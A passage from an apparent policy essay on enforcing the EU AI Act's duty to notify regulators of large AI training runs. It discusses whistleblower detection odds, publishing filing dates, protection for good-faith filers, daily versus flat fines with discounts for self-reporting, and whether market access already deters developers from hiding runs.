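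Employees often know about a run before any of these traces appear. If they report a breach through the AI Office's confidential channel, Article 87 of the AI Act gives them the protections of the EU's whistleblower directive. Suppose 200 people know about an unreported run and each has a 0.2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 33%, above the 22% that made consultation worthwhile in the earlier example.

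That calculation is optimistic, because colleagues share the same loyalties and fears and may not know that anything is wrong. An engineer can see that a large run has started but may not know whether the legal department has notified EU regulators. Developers could be required to tell the staff working on a run when they filed its notice, which would take almost no effort.

The open letter of November 2026 calls on the EU to verify the evaluation results that developers declare, as well as their compute. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote it with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, the letter also calls on the Commission to follow up its requests for information with the full range of its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. In the inequality, these steps would raise both the chance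 of detection and the expected penalty. Raising only one of them achieves less, since a large fine does little to deter a developer that doesn't expect to pay it.

### Rewarding early notice

Confidentiality makes developers more willing to file early, and few would submit a detailed training plan without it. But it also prevents anyone outside the regulator from noticing that a filing is missing. A reasonable compromise is to keep the contents secret but publish that a filing was made, and on what date, after the model's release, or after a year if the developer doesn't release it. Competitors would learn little by then, and the developer's employees could compare the date with what they remember.

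Protection for good-faith filers would reduce the fear that filing a notice will lead to punishment. If a developer reported a weakness in its cluster's security and fixed it by an agreed date, the regulator wouldn't fine it for the weakness. But a developer could then list every conceivable problem in vague terms to protect itself, so the protection should cover only specific facts that the developer reports before the regulator asks.

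A fixed reply time would limit the cost of delay, which was the largest item in the consultation example, and let developers include the wait in their schedules. However, an overloaded regulator might miss the deadline.

Regular reports would avoid much of the argument over when a developer "knew". A company that has to list its planned runs every quarter can't easily claim it was still finishing an estimate. It might still describe a firm plan as tentative, but that would be riskier if a senior manager had to sign the report.

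Penalties that grow daily seem like an obvious answer to lateness, and the AI Act already lets the Commission consider how long a breach lasted when it sets a fine. A flat fine gives a developer that has missed the deadline a reason to stay silent, because filing late means admitting the breach and paying a fine it would otherwise pay only if the regulator found out.

Daily penalties can also discourage a developer from filing once it is late enough. Suppose a developer owes €1 million for each day of delay, and if it stays silent there is a 20% chance that the regulator discovers the run after a year. Staying silent then costs €73 million on average. Filing is less expensive than that after 10 days, when the developer owes €10 million, but not after 80 days, when it owes €80 million.

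The law could charge developers that come forward only a tenth of the daily rate. At any point in the year, filing would then cost less than staying silent. But a developer that would lose €50 million by waiting could deliberately start training on schedule, file 42 days late and pay €4.2 million. The discount should be available only to developers that have not started the run, or that pause it when they file. Others could get a smaller reduction, large enough to make coming forward worthwhile but too small to make it profitable to file late on purpose.

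Very heavy penalties would also lead cautious companies to file when they don't need to, as EU institutions did before the 2013 deadline. With perhaps fifteen frontier runs a year, a regulator could easily handle a few unnecessary notices. The burden would be greater if the threshold were low enough to cover hundreds of companies.

### Do large developers file anyway?

All this arguably matters little for the largest developers, which sell to governments, banks and hospitals that may not want to buy from a company caught hiding a training run. These developers also want to keep selling in Europe, where officials demand that AI companies prove their compliance in order to operate, according to The Jerusalem Post's *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms*. If a developer sells €2 billion of services a year in the EU, losing access for three months would cost it about €500 million in sales,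 more than the €300 million maximum fine in the earlier example.

The public record fits this argument so far. No developer is publicly known to have hidden a run that it had to report under the AI Act. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the Act. But the breach affected another company, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret. A training run inside a company's own data centre is much easier to hide. The duty to notify is also new and takes little effort to meet, so compliance today doesn't show that developers would accept an eight-week wait.

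The risk of reputational damage deters a developer only if other people would learn about the breach. When the Commission first used its enforcement powers in August, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, didn't tell Euractiv which companies had received its requests. Withholding the names may encourage companies to cooperate, but it also prevents customers and investors from reacting to a poor answer.

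Reputation and market access give a developer little reason to report a model it plans to keep in-house. The law would first have to require notice of such models, and regulators would then have to rely on cloud records, energy data and employees to find them.
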